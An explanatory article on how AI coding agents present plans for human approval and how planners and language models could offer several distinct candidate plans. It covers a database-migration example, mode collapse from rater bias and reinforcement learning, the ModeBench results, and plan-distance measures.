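# Generating distinct candidate plans for human review of AI agents

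## Reviewing a plan before an AI agent acts on it

An AI agent is a system that plans how to reach a goal and carries out the steps itself, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Most of today's agents have a language model at their core. Because an agent can delete files or take a service offline, several products have it write a plan and wait for a person to approve it before acting. The person usually sees one plan. Researchers in automated planning have asked since before language models arrived whether a person would be better served by several different plans, and how a program could find them.

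A plan is a sequence of actions that should lead from the present situation to a goal. The term has an exact meaning in symbolic planning, where a program searches for plans in an explicit model of the available actions. *Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) defines a planning task as Π = ⟨P, A, I, G⟩, where P is the set of facts that can be true or false, A is the set of actions, I is the initial state and G is the goal. Every action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it) and effects (facts that it changes). A sequence of actions solves the task if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. To request several plans, the paper adds two numbers to the task: k, the number of plans to return, and c, a quality bound that no plan's cost may exceed. Without the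 bound, a planner could reach k by returning plans with needless detours.

A language-model agent normally has no such model of actions. It writes its plan in prose, with no guarantee that the steps work, so the reviewer must check them. The reviewer is the person who compares, corrects, approves or rejects plans. A candidate plan is one that the system proposes before anyone has chosen, and the short list is the few candidates that the reviewer sees.

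### Plan mode

Plan mode in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, is a typical way to let users review a plan before the agent acts. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) announced the feature in March 2026, and one of its sample requests was "research how to migrate this database".

Google's *Plan Mode* describes a process that starts with the user stating a goal. The agent investigates with read-only tools, listing directories, searching the code and the web, and looking at outside material such as a database's structure. It may write only its own plan files. It reports its findings and proposes a strategy, sometimes with questions or alternative approaches, and waits for the user's informal agreement. It then drafts one detailed plan as a text file, which the user can approve, edit, send back with comments or cancel. Approval lifts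 the read-only restriction, and the agent begins the work.

So alternatives can come up in conversation, before anyone has worked them out step by step, but the formal review covers a single document. In Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools*, the tool that ends the planning phase takes the location of one plan file. If the user rejects the plan, their feedback goes to the model so that it can refine that plan. The approval menu lets the user choose between accepting all later edits automatically and going through them by hand, but both options carry out the same plan.

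Other products work similarly. Junie, a coding agent from the software company JetBrains, produces a design document, and in *Plan Mode* JetBrains invites users to challenge the document's assumptions before the agent writes any code. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, presents a plan and gives the user two ways to approve it and one option to keep planning, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Google's Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on June 18, 2026, while companies with licences and holders of paid keys would keep access. Its successor, Antigravity CLI, also has a plan mode, according to the release notes *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.0*.

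Restrictions on what an agent can do while planning vary in strictness. *What is plan mode* (December 2025) reported that Claude Code's plan mode relied on a short prompt and that the file-editing tool stayed available throughout. Anthropic's current documentation describes a stricter version, in which edits are blocked until the user approves, except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions.

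An agent can also act on a plan that no person has reviewed. When a script runs Gemini CLI unattended, the software approves the plan automatically and proceeds without further prompts. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in an "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic advises against using that mode as a substitute for reviewing sensitive operations, and moving a company's customer records would surely count as one.

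### One migration, five plans

Suppose that an agent must move a company's customer database to a new system. A database migration, as Google Cloud's *Database migration* defines it, transfers the data from a source to a target, switches users over, and then retires the source. The agent could propose any of these:

| Plan | Actions | What customers notice |
|---|---|---|
| A (overnight copy) | back up, stop the service, copy everything, check, switch, restart | one long outage at night |
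| A2 | plan A plus "notify staff" | the same outage |
| B (live copy) | back up, copy everything, mirror new writes, check, switch | a brief interruption |
| C (batches) | back up, split the customers into groups, copy one batch, check, route that batch to the new system, repeat | short interruptions, one group at a time |
| D | plan A with other tools, so that all six action names differ | the same outage as in plan A |

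Plan A is the simple one because nobody can change the data while the copy runs, so the copy cannot fall behind. The drawback is the outage, which grows in proportion to the volume of data, according to Microsoft's *Compare online and offline migrations*. Google Cloud adds that the acceptable outage has to be long enough for testing as well as copying.

Plan B keeps the service running, so customers keep changing records while the agent copies them. The migration software has to capture every change, preferably by reading the source database's transaction log, and repeat it in the target in the same order. Copying the last changes just before the switch requires a short pause, and Google Cloud says truly zero downtime is impossible. Microsoft rates the live method as more complex than the offline one and as a heavier load on the source system. The live method also takes longer overall, although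 customers notice less of it.

With plan C the company can move a small group of customers first and learn from what goes wrong. Cockroach Labs' *Migration Granularity* recommends phases for large databases because a failure then affects only the customers in the current batch. But the team has to repeat the checking and switching for every batch, so the migration takes longer. The plan also won't work if the application cannot send some customers to the new system while the others stay on the old one. AWS's *Cutover stage* describes a phased switch as easier to reverse, since the old environment is still serving part of the traffic. Once the new system has accepted new data, though, the old copy is out of date, and going back means copying those records to the old system. That is true of every plan in the table, but under plan C it would at first affect only one batch.

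Plans A2 and D add no new options. Under A, A2 and D alike, customers lose the service for a night while the company copies everything at once. A2 also notifies the staff, which doesn't change the outage, and D describes the same approach using different action names. Plan B shares four action names with plan A (back up, copy everything, check, switch), so counting shared names would make D seem more different from A than B is. The five plans offer three real choices. A reviewer whose short list consisted of A, A2 and D would have three times as much to read as one who saw only A, without gaining another option. A language model could easily produce such a list, because these models tend to return a few kinds of answer even when others are equally valid.

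Symbolic planning has the same problem. Abdelwahed and colleagues give an example with planetary rovers that compares two sets of three plans. The set with only two kinds of plan scores better than the set with three kinds on two common distance scores, and ties with it on another.

Whether two plans count as "the same" depends on the reviewer. If the staff had never used the tools in plan D, or the company had no licence for them, D would be different from A, though both plans would still affect customers in the same way.

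### Why show more than one plan

Three arguments favour giving the reviewer plans A, B and C instead of plan A alone. Each is a hypothesis about people and could be false even if software produced the plans flawlessly.

Someone who asks for a migration rarely says how many hours of outage they would tolerate, or how much engineering effort they would spend to avoid an outage. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) treat such gaps as normal. In their harder case, the planner has no information about the user's preferences. In the milder case, it is given the attributes of a plan that matter to the user, but not how much weight each one carries. For instance, a business traveller cares far more about the length of a flight than its cost, but would struggle to say exactly how much more. Nguyen and colleagues represent the missing weights as a probability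 distribution and look for the small set of plans most likely to include the one the user would prefer.

In an invented example that leaves out plan C, plan A scores 8 for outage and 2 for effort, and plan B scores 1 for outage and 7 for effort, with lower scores better. If the reviewer puts weight w on outage and 1 − w on effort, plan A's total is 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w, and plan B's is w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 6w. Plan A is better whenever w is below 5/12. If the agent doesn't know w and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it has a 42% chance of matching the reviewer's preference by showing only plan A, and a 58% chance by showing only plan B. If it shows both, the better one is always on the list, but if it shows A and D, the chance is still 42%.

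The arithmetic depends on the reviewer recognising the better plan on sight. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that users could inspect a large set, which is one reason they keep the set small, and their experiments compare planning methods with one another. Asking the user a question also takes less effort than presenting several plans. "Can the service be down overnight?" might be enough to decide between A and B, and Gemini CLI has a tool for asking such questions. Full plans seem most useful when the user cannot answer until they see the consequences written out, or when the agent does not know what to ask. A fair test would compare people who see several plans with people who see one plan after a good question, and measure which group more often ends up with the plan they prefer.

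Another argument for comparing plans is that it exposes hidden assumptions. *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, a 1969 management paper, proposed that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest better ones. It cited a field study at the company RMK Abrasives as evidence that its method revealed assumptions. In the migration, plan A assumes that the night is long enough and that no customer needs the service then. A reviewer who reads plan A alone may pass over "stop the service" as a technical detail, but is more likely to see it as a decision after reading plan B, which has no such step. Plan B assumes that the old system can bear the extra load, and plan C assumes that different customers' traffic can go to different systems.

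Some indirect support comes from interface design. In the 2006 paper *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues had 48 students and recent graduates try out paper mock-ups of a household heating control. The three designs had identical functions. Thirty-six people used one design each, and twelve used all three. Every design scored lower among the people who used all three. On a ten-point scale, the scores fell from 9.08 to 8.13, from 7.92 to 6.89, and from 8.83 to 8.39, though the last drop was not statistically significant. These people also criticised the designs more, and more strongly. The researchers had expected them to make more constructive suggestions as well, but they did not.

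That gives some reason to think that people judge a proposal less critically when they see it alone. It is weaker evidence that alternatives help reviewers catch errors, because a lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate, and the participants had used the designs, whereas someone reviewing a plan can only read it. To test this properly, an experimenter would plant a known fault in a plan and count how many reviewers find it with and without alternatives beside it. Comparison also probably does little to expose an assumption that every plan shares. If plans A, B and C all begin with a backup, comparing them gives reviewers no reason to ask whether the backup can be restored.

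The remaining argument for presenting plans A, B and C is that the reviewer then makes the decision, which seems right if the reviewer must also answer to the customers. An agent that presents only plan A has already chosen to leave customers without the service for a night to spare the company a more complicated migration, and the reviewer can only approve that choice or send it back. For a trivial task, that is probably good enough.

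Offering several plans can give a reviewer less control than it appears to. A reviewer who accepts the first plan listed, or the one the agent recommends, is still just approving what the agent proposes, and has more to read. The measure that matters is overreliance, meaning how often people accept the AI's proposal when it is wrong, and a longer list could raise or lower it. The list also contains only the plans the agent generates. If it leaves out moving customers in batches, a reviewer who doesn't know that method won't notice the omission.

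## Why planners and language models settle on one plan

Symbolic planners and language models both tend to return one plan when several would work, but for different reasons. A symbolic planner stops searching once it has a plan. A language model could write several different plans for a database migration, but its training can make one of them far more probable than the others.

### How a search drops equally good plans

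Many symbolic planners use A\*, an algorithm that builds plans one action at a time and keeps a list of partial plans it could extend next. It estimates the total cost of completing each partial plan as f = g + h, where g is the cost of the actions so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. A\* always takes a partial plan with the lowest f, and it stops when the plan it takes has reached the goal. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, no other plan has a lower cost than the one A\* returns.

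Suppose that plans A and B cost the same. Both need a backup (cost 1), a full copy (4), a check (2) and a switch (1). Plan A adds stopping the service (1) and restarting it (1), and plan B adds mirroring new writes (2), so each costs 10. Assume too that no other plan is as cheap and that h is exact. After the backup, the planner can go on in two ways:

| Next action | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
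| stop the service (plan A) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| copy everything while the service runs (plan B) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The two entries have the same f, so the planner needs a tie-breaking rule. A common one, according to *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (Fukunaga, 2026), picks the entry with the lower h and settles any remaining ties by the order in which entries joined the list, or at random. Here plan B has the lower h. Each later step of plan B has an even lower h, so the planner follows it to the end and stops, leaving "stop the service" in the list. Plan B wins because copying takes a lot of work and leaves less to do afterward. What customers would notice does not affect the choice. Under another standard rule, which picks the newest entry, the result depends on the order in which the planner generates the two actions. If "stop the service" comes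 last, the planner returns plan A.

A\* also drops alternatives during the search because it keeps only one path to each state. When a second path reaches the same state at the same cost, A\* discards it. This is mostly useful, since "back up, notify staff" and "notify staff, back up" end in the same state and no reviewer needs both. But suppose the company could either copy the data over the network or send it on disks by courier, at equal cost. If the planner's model contains only the fact "data copied", both routes lead to the same state and the planner keeps whichever it found first. A reviewer might care a great deal about customer records going by courier, but the model doesn't record how the data was copied.

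Researchers usually compare tie-breaking rules by speed. In *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search*, Asai and Fukunaga (2017) found that the rule has a large effect on performance when some actions have zero cost, because many partial plans then share the same f. A migration model that counted only minutes of outage would have this property, since backing up and notifying staff would add no minutes. Fukunaga later compared nine standard rules and proved that none is best on every problem. In one grid example, a rule that prefers older entries expanded 10 states and a rule that prefers newer ones expanded 27, and transposing the grid reversed the result. These figures measure search effort, and every rule still returns a lowest-cost plan. Speed therefore gives no general reason to prefer a rule that yields plan B to one that yields plan A, so the plan that reaches the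 reviewer depends largely on an arbitrary programming choice.

A planner that accepts any valid plan stops even sooner, at the first one that reaches the goal, and may miss better plans as well as equally good ones. Either kind of planner can find the plans it missed if it keeps searching.

### Raters favour typical text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If plan A has 95% of the probability, repeated requests will mostly produce plan A. Researchers call each distinct kind of correct solution, whatever its wording, a mode. In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few modes even though others are equally valid.

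Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large collection. In a common next stage, people rate the model's responses, and further training makes highly rated responses more probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the ratings cause some of the loss of variety, because raters prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They call this preference typicality bias.

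One test of whether raters favor typical text used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The test took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how much helpfulness rose with the probability a base model gave the text. The estimated weight was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. This is good evidence that raters reward something that correlates with typicality, but weaker evidence that the reward is undeserved, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical.

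The effect on training follows from a short derivation in *Verbalized Sampling*. Write π_ref(y) for the base model's probability of response y, and r_true(y) for the response's real quality. If raters add a bonus for typical text, the reward is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where α is the strength of the bias. (The paper also has a noise term, but it is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels.) Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

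average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term measures how far π has moved from the base model, and β sets the penalty for moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. That requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same number for every response, and solving for π gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means that the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. Substituting the biased reward turns the bonus into an extra power of π_ref:

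π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Since α and β are positive, γ is greater than 1. Among responses of equal quality, the exponential factor is the same and cancels, which leaves π\* ∝ π_ref^γ. Without the bias, γ would be 1 and training would preserve the base model's proportions among those responses.

Suppose the base model gives plans A, B and C shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the plans are equally good, and γ is 3. Cubing the shares gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16, so the shares after training are about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that three independent draws include all three plans falls from 18% to 4%, and the chance that they all produce the same plan rises from 16% to 48%.

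A less typical plan can still become the most probable, but the bias means it has to be better by a wider margin. For plan C to become as probable as plan A, its real quality would have to exceed plan A's by 0.92β without the bias and by 2.75β with it.

However, the formula applies to exact texts, and the example treats each plan as a single text. If plan A's share of 0.5 were spread evenly over ten wordings, each would have 0.05, and their cubes would add up to only 0.00125. Plan B, with all of its 0.3 in one standard wording, would then dominate. The HelpSteer estimates also don't give a value for γ, because they use the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, and because β differs between training runs. The derivation therefore predicts the direction of the change, but its size has to be measured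 experimentally.

Those experiments had mixed results. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. A request for a migration plan is an instruction, so that result is a reason not to assume that the bias always matters much. Zhang and colleagues think much of the variety remains in the trained model, and they propose a prompt that asks for several responses and their probabilities.

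### Reinforcement learning repeats early favourites

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and an update makes the right ones more probable. No rater's taste enters into it, but the method can still narrow a model. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, explain how. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

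Suppose an agent is trained on the migration and graded by a program that checks only whether every record has reached the new database. Plans A, B and C all pass. At first, the agent produces plan A 30% of the time, plan B 20% and plan C 10%, and fails the other 40%.

1. The agent makes 16 attempts. On average 4.8 of them follow plan A, 3.2 follow plan B and 1.6 follow plan C.
2. The checker gives every successful attempt the same reward, whichever plan it followed.
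3. The update reinforces each successful attempt equally. Plan A had three times as many successes as plan C, so it receives three times as much reinforcement in total.
4. The next round starts with plan A further ahead, and the agent samples it more often still.

d'Aliberti and colleagues analyse a simplified model of this loop, in which each mode has a score that determines its probability. An update raises the score of a correct mode in proportion to its current probability times the failure rate. Two large updates of this kind (a step size of 5) would take the agent in the example from 60% success to 94%. Plan A's share of the successes would rise from 50% to 60%, and plan C's would fall from 17% to 11%. If one correct mode starts ahead of all the others, the model ends up in the limit with all of its probability on that mode.

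Once a mode is rare, it is hard to recover. A plan with a 1% chance per attempt appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts, and an update can't directly reinforce a success that wasn't sampled. The expected size of the plan's updates also shrinks with its probability.

The reward does not favour this outcome, since an agent that always succeeds with an even mix of A, B and C earns the same reward as one that always returns A. Better raters could in principle remove typicality bias, but here the marking is already impartial, and the narrowing comes from the agent learning only from its own recent attempts. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes the same tendency in training that maximises average reward alone. It also gives an example of a model with little variety: the openly available Qwen3-8B, asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, gave 18 different shades.

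### Counting the solutions a model finds

To measure the narrowing, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct answers. A program checks every answer and identifies its mode, so a reworded answer doesn't count as a different one. The problems come in five types and five levels of difficulty. The last column gives the average number of known solutions per problem at the easiest level.

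| Type | Task | What makes two answers different | Known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | colour the remaining points so that no linked pair matches | any point has another colour | 6.3 |
| Countdown | reach a target number with the given numbers | a different calculation, ignoring the order of terms in a sum or product | 4.5 |
| Python factors | write a one-line function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | the function returns other factors | 229 |
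| MathIR | solve an equation with steps from a menu | the equation passes through other intermediate forms | 5 |
| PantryPlan | choose ingredients that meet dietary limits | another set of ingredients | 18 |

Simply counting the different correct answers in a batch would favour accurate models, because they produce more correct answers to count. The benchmark's main measure avoids this by looking only at correct answers. If q is a mode's share of them, pairwise correct-mode diversity is

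PCMD = 1 − Σq²,

where the sum runs over all modes. This is the probability that two correct answers, drawn independently, belong to different modes. It is 0 if every correct answer is the same, and 1 − 1/m if the answers are spread evenly over m modes. For the three migration plans above, it would be 0.62 with the original shares and 0.36 after sharpening. The quantity 1/(1 − PCMD) converts the result into an effective number of equally common modes, which in the example falls from 2.6 to 1.6.

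d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven leading models from 2026 on the first three levels, with eight answers per problem. The models were right on 0.991 of the questions, with a mean PCMD of 0.232, or about 1.3 effective modes. The most varied of the small models, those under two billion parameters, reached 0.570 but solved only 0.273 of its problems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered the Level 3 graph problems correctly all 1,024 times, but its eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. In 95.1% of pairs, the two answers were identical, compared with about 19% if the model had spread its answers evenly. Generating 512 answers per problem on a smaller sample raised the average only to 1.72 colourings. On the Python problems at the same level, the model found an average of 1.34 solutions out of roughly 355. It did better on PantryPlan, where it found between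 4.9 and 6.9 of the 16 or 17 known sets of ingredients.

Leading models repeat themselves on such problems, but the cause can't be determined from these figures because the researchers could test those models only after training. The evidence about training comes from small open models. Qwen2.5-3B's PCMD fell after training in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three reinforcement learning methods and five problem types. In the worst case, the number of Python problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to 22. Extending one set of training runs by half did not restore the variety, but regularly training the model on one stored example of each solution it had found preserved much more of it.

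Some of the repetition also depends on the prompt. The standard MathIR prompt included guidance about the order of operations, and without it GPT-5.6 Sol found almost one more solution per problem, on average, in eight correct answers. A reviewer would lose nothing by not seeing some of the missing modes, because two colourings can be the same pattern with the colours renamed, much as plan D is plan A with other tools.

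### Moves in a game and searches in a house

A model can also lose variety by imitating examples. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on four variants of tic-tac-toe, games small enough for a solver to work out the best moves. The standard training data paired each position with only the first optimal move in the solver's list, even where several were equally good, so the model learned to follow the solver's arbitrary ordering. Accuracy rose, but the variety of moves fell sharply, and it fell almost to zero when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

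Better play leaves fewer sensible moves, so the researchers calculated the most variety a player could keep at any given accuracy. They measured variety as entropy, which is zero for a player that always makes the same move in a position. If three of six legal moves are optimal, a perfect player that chooses evenly among them has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The trained models' entropy was well below the maximum for their accuracy, and much of the drop in entropy came in the first few rounds of training, before accuracy had risen to match.

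The remedy was to include every optimal move in the training data while keeping the number of examples the same, which preserved much more variety. When they answered directly, models trained this way were often still less accurate than models trained on single moves. When they reasoned first, they were about as accurate on positions from the training data and chose more varied moves. The remedy requires a solver that can list all the best moves, and no such solver exists for a database migration.

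The study also found that reasoning lowered the variety of moves, compared with answering directly, in 21 of 24 comparisons. In the other three, direct answers already had almost no variety. Reasoning clearly improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Sha and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning may amplify a slight initial preference until one move dominates, though they did not test this. ModeBench's results are more mixed. Turning reasoning off raised PCMD from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.293 to 0.426 for Kimi K3, but lowered it from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol. All five models in that comparison solved fewer problems without reasoning, so turning it off would be a poor way to get more plans.

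Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Align While Search*, studied agents that look for an object in a simulated household. The room layout and the object's location changed between runs, so the searches should have differed too. But an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, produced only 21 distinct action sequences per 100 searches, while the researchers' own method produced 50. They also tested an agent trained on expert searches. In homes with familiar layouts but objects in new places, it repeated room sequences from its training in 84.5% of searches.

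More than half of that agent's failures occurred during such repeats, which Bae and colleagues take as a sign that it was not adapting to what it saw. This is weak evidence that repetition caused the failures, since a pattern present in 84.5% of searches would appear in most failures anyway. Repeating a search order is also a slightly different problem from failing to produce several candidate plans. An agent that searches every house in the same order is ignoring its surroundings, and it might do so even if it could offer several routes through one house.

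### When models are too varied

Skobelev and colleagues dispute the idea that language models always produce too little variety. They use a collision ratio, which is the rate at which two responses from a model match divided by the rate at which two responses from people match. A ratio of 1 means the model's responses are as varied as people's, a higher ratio means they are less varied, and a lower ratio means they are more varied.

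On survey questions, three of four small models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, measured by how similar the programs' structure was, the two Gemma models were too uniform and the two Qwen models too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards 1 from both directions. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. With fewer examples, the ratio could move further from 1. One Qwen model began close to 1 and rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

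The paper also proves that fine-tuning on limited data can make a model too uniform or too varied, with no inherent bias toward either. Its evidence that fine-tuning makes models too varied is weaker than its evidence that it makes them too uniform. The two Qwen models were already too varied before fine-tuning, and in the experiments with artificial languages, the excess variety appeared in a model that had started from random weights. Still, the programming result refutes any claim that every trained model is too uniform on every task.

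These findings are compatible with the board-game study. If the training data contain only one move per position, a model that imitates them closely will also produce only one. Skobelev and colleagues prove more generally that a model close enough to the distribution it imitates must repeat itself about as often as that distribution does. Their result does not cover reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of matching a set of human answers.

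The human level is also the wrong target for a short list. If nine engineers in ten would choose the overnight copy, a model that matched them would propose it nine times in ten. Its collision ratio would be 1, but the reviewer would rarely see plan B or C. ModeBench's comparison with all the known solutions is closer to what a reviewer needs.

### How close these tasks come to an agent's plan

The household search most resembles an agent's work in form, because the agent takes a series of actions in a place it can only partly see. The programs in Skobelev and colleagues' study most resemble a written plan in form, because they have many parts that must work together. The study's measure compares structure, though, so two programs could count as different while doing the same thing in much the same way. PantryPlan is the most plan-like part of ModeBench because it requires choosing a combination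 under several constraints, but an answer is only a short list of ingredients. Graph colourings and tic-tac-toe moves resemble plans even less, because they have complete rules and answers that a program can check, while a migration plan has neither.

An agent asked repeatedly for a migration plan would therefore mostly return the same approach, though this is only a reasonable guess. Developers may train agents on both human ratings and checked tasks, so both mechanisms could be at work. Testing this directly would take little effort, since it would only require requesting the same plan fifty times and having engineers sort the results by approach. The engineers would first have to agree on when two plans count as the same, because prose plans have no verifier like ModeBench's.

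## Measuring how different plans are and picking a varied short list

A program that picks a short list also needs a rule for when two plans count as the same. Planning researchers usually use a plan distance, a number that measures how different two plans are under a stated definition. Most run from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common).

### Actions, states and causal links

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2012), in *Generating diverse plans to handle unknown and partially known user preferences*, use three distances for planners that have no information about what the user wants. The simplest compares actions. If X and Y are the sets of actions in two plans, the distance is

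1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

where |X ∩ Y| is the number of actions that both plans contain and |X ∪ Y| is the number that at least one of them contains. In the migration example, plan A (overnight copy) has six actions and plan B (live copy) has five. Four actions are in both plans and seven are in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 4/7 = 3/7. Plan C (batches) has five actions, since "repeat" only means doing some of them again.

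| | A2 | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 3/7 | 7/9 | 1 |
| A2 | | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1 |
| B | | | 3/4 | 1 |
| C | | | | 1 |

This distance also ignores the order of the steps, because a set has no order. A version of plan A that switched customers over before checking the data would be at distance 0 from plan A, even though customers would then be using unchecked records.

The state distance compares two plans by their states, meaning the set of facts that hold after each step. Nguyen and colleagues apply the same formula to the two plans' states after each step and take the average. If one plan is longer, each of its extra states counts as 1. Plan D, which is plan A with other tools, would be at distance 0 from A by this measure, provided the model describes the tools only by their effects.

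But the step-by-step comparison is sensitive to timing. Suppose each action adds one permanent fact. If plan A2 notifies the staff at the end, it is 1/7 away from plan A. If it notifies them at the start, every later step happens one position late, and the distance rises to about 0.60. A variant of the formula, which assumes the shorter plan stays in its final state, still gives 0.48.

Causal links record which action supplies a fact that a later action needs. In plan A, "stop the service" supplies the fact that no data are changing, which "copy everything" needs. The causal-link distance applies the set formula to these links. "Notify staff" adds no link if it has no preconditions and no later action depends on it, so A2 would be at distance 0 from A. Plan D would still be at distance 1, because every link includes the names of the actions it connects.

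Nguyen and colleagues compared the three distances on a set of delivery problems. When they required a minimum action distance between plans, the plans in the resulting sets were on average 1.26 times as far apart by states as by actions, and almost twice as far apart by causal links. When they required a minimum state distance instead, the action distance was about half as large. The action requirement was the hardest to meet. Their planner satisfied it for 237 combinations of set size and minimum distance, compared with 462 for states and 565 for causal links.

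That makes action distance the most demanding of the three, but the comparison doesn't involve users. Nguyen and colleagues connect the distances to preferences by assuming that a user is less likely to find two plans equally attractive if their actions, states or links differ. Plans A and D are a counterexample for actions and links, unless the reviewer cares about the tools.

### Choosing the list

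A short list needs a score for the whole set. This can be the average distance over all pairs of plans or the minimum distance, which is the distance between the two most similar plans.

The average distance can hide duplicates. A list of A, A2 and D has an average of 0.71, while A, B and C have an average of 0.65. A and A2 are nearly identical, but D's distance of 1 from each of them raises the first list's average. The minimum distance ranks the lists correctly, at 1/7 for the first and 3/7 for the second. The minimum seems the better choice for a short list, where a duplicate wastes a large share of the reviewer's reading.

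Finding the best list can take a lot of computation. There are only ten ways to choose three plans from five, but more than eight trillion ways to choose five from a thousand. According to *Polyscene* (2026), some planners generate a large set and then pick from it by clustering or greedy selection, while others use mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method. Greedy selection builds the list one plan at a time:

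1. Put one plan on the list, such as the cheapest.
2. For every other plan, find the distance to the nearest plan already on the list.
3. Add the plan for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is full.

Starting from plan A, the program adds D, at distance 1. It then compares A2 (1/7 from A), B (3/7) and C (7/9), and adds C. The list of A, D and C has a minimum distance of 0.78. Checking all ten possible lists shows that A2, C and D do slightly better, at 0.80. Greedy selection missed that list because it always keeps its first choice, which was A.

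Neither list is good. Both include the overnight outage twice under different action names and leave out plan B, which would keep the service running apart from a brief interruption. The supposedly optimal list also has A2 instead of A only because of the extra step. So the search works properly, and the problem is the distance measure.

### Padding and relabelling

Plan A2 is an example of padding, which means adding actions that the plan doesn't need. Adding an unneeded action that plan C lacks moves plan A further from C. With n such actions the distance is (7 + n)/(9 + n), so one action raises it from 0.78 to 0.80 and eleven raise it to 0.90.

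Some distances have no upper limit. *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics* (Coman and Muñoz-Avila, 2011) discusses a measure that counts the actions found in only one of two plans, without dividing by the total. A planner could then keep making a plan more "different" by driving a truck back and forth between two places. In the paper's experiments, the planner that used this measure did tend to add unnecessary actions.

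Plan D is an example of relabelling, in which the names change but the approach doesn't. *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* (Bryce, 2014) describes two plans that follow the same route with different trucks and have an action distance of 1. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer warehouse example, with two 15-action plans that differ only in the truck. Nine actions in each plan name the truck and the other six don't, so the plans share 6 of 24 distinct actions and the distance is 0.75. The same paper shows the opposite problem with two plans that contain identical actions but deliver the crates in a different order. Their action distance is 0, although the researchers consider them clearly different. The researchers propose comparing when each plan achieves each part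 of the goal, which makes the two truck plans identical and separates the reordered ones.

In *Measuring Plan Diversity*, Goldman and Kuter (2015) report that earlier measures can give inconsistent results on the same plans. Their alternative uses a file-compression program to estimate how much information one plan contains that another does not. They found strengths and weaknesses in every measure they tested, including their own.

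Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, introduced three further measures to expose problems that an average distance conceals:

- Uniqueness counts the plans that remain after removing those that only reorder or pad another plan in the set. In a list of A, A2 and D, it would count two plans.
- The parsimony ratio divides the length of the shortest working plan that uses only a plan's own actions by the length of the plan itself. Plan A2 scores 6/7, because its other six actions are enough. The closer the ratio is to 1, the less padding there is.
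- Overlap counts the plans that two planners both found, so it measures how much a second planner adds. It does not compare plans within one list.

Uniqueness would not flag the list of A2, C and D, because plan A isn't there for comparison, but parsimony would flag A2. Neither measure would flag D, which has no wasted steps and shares no action with the others.

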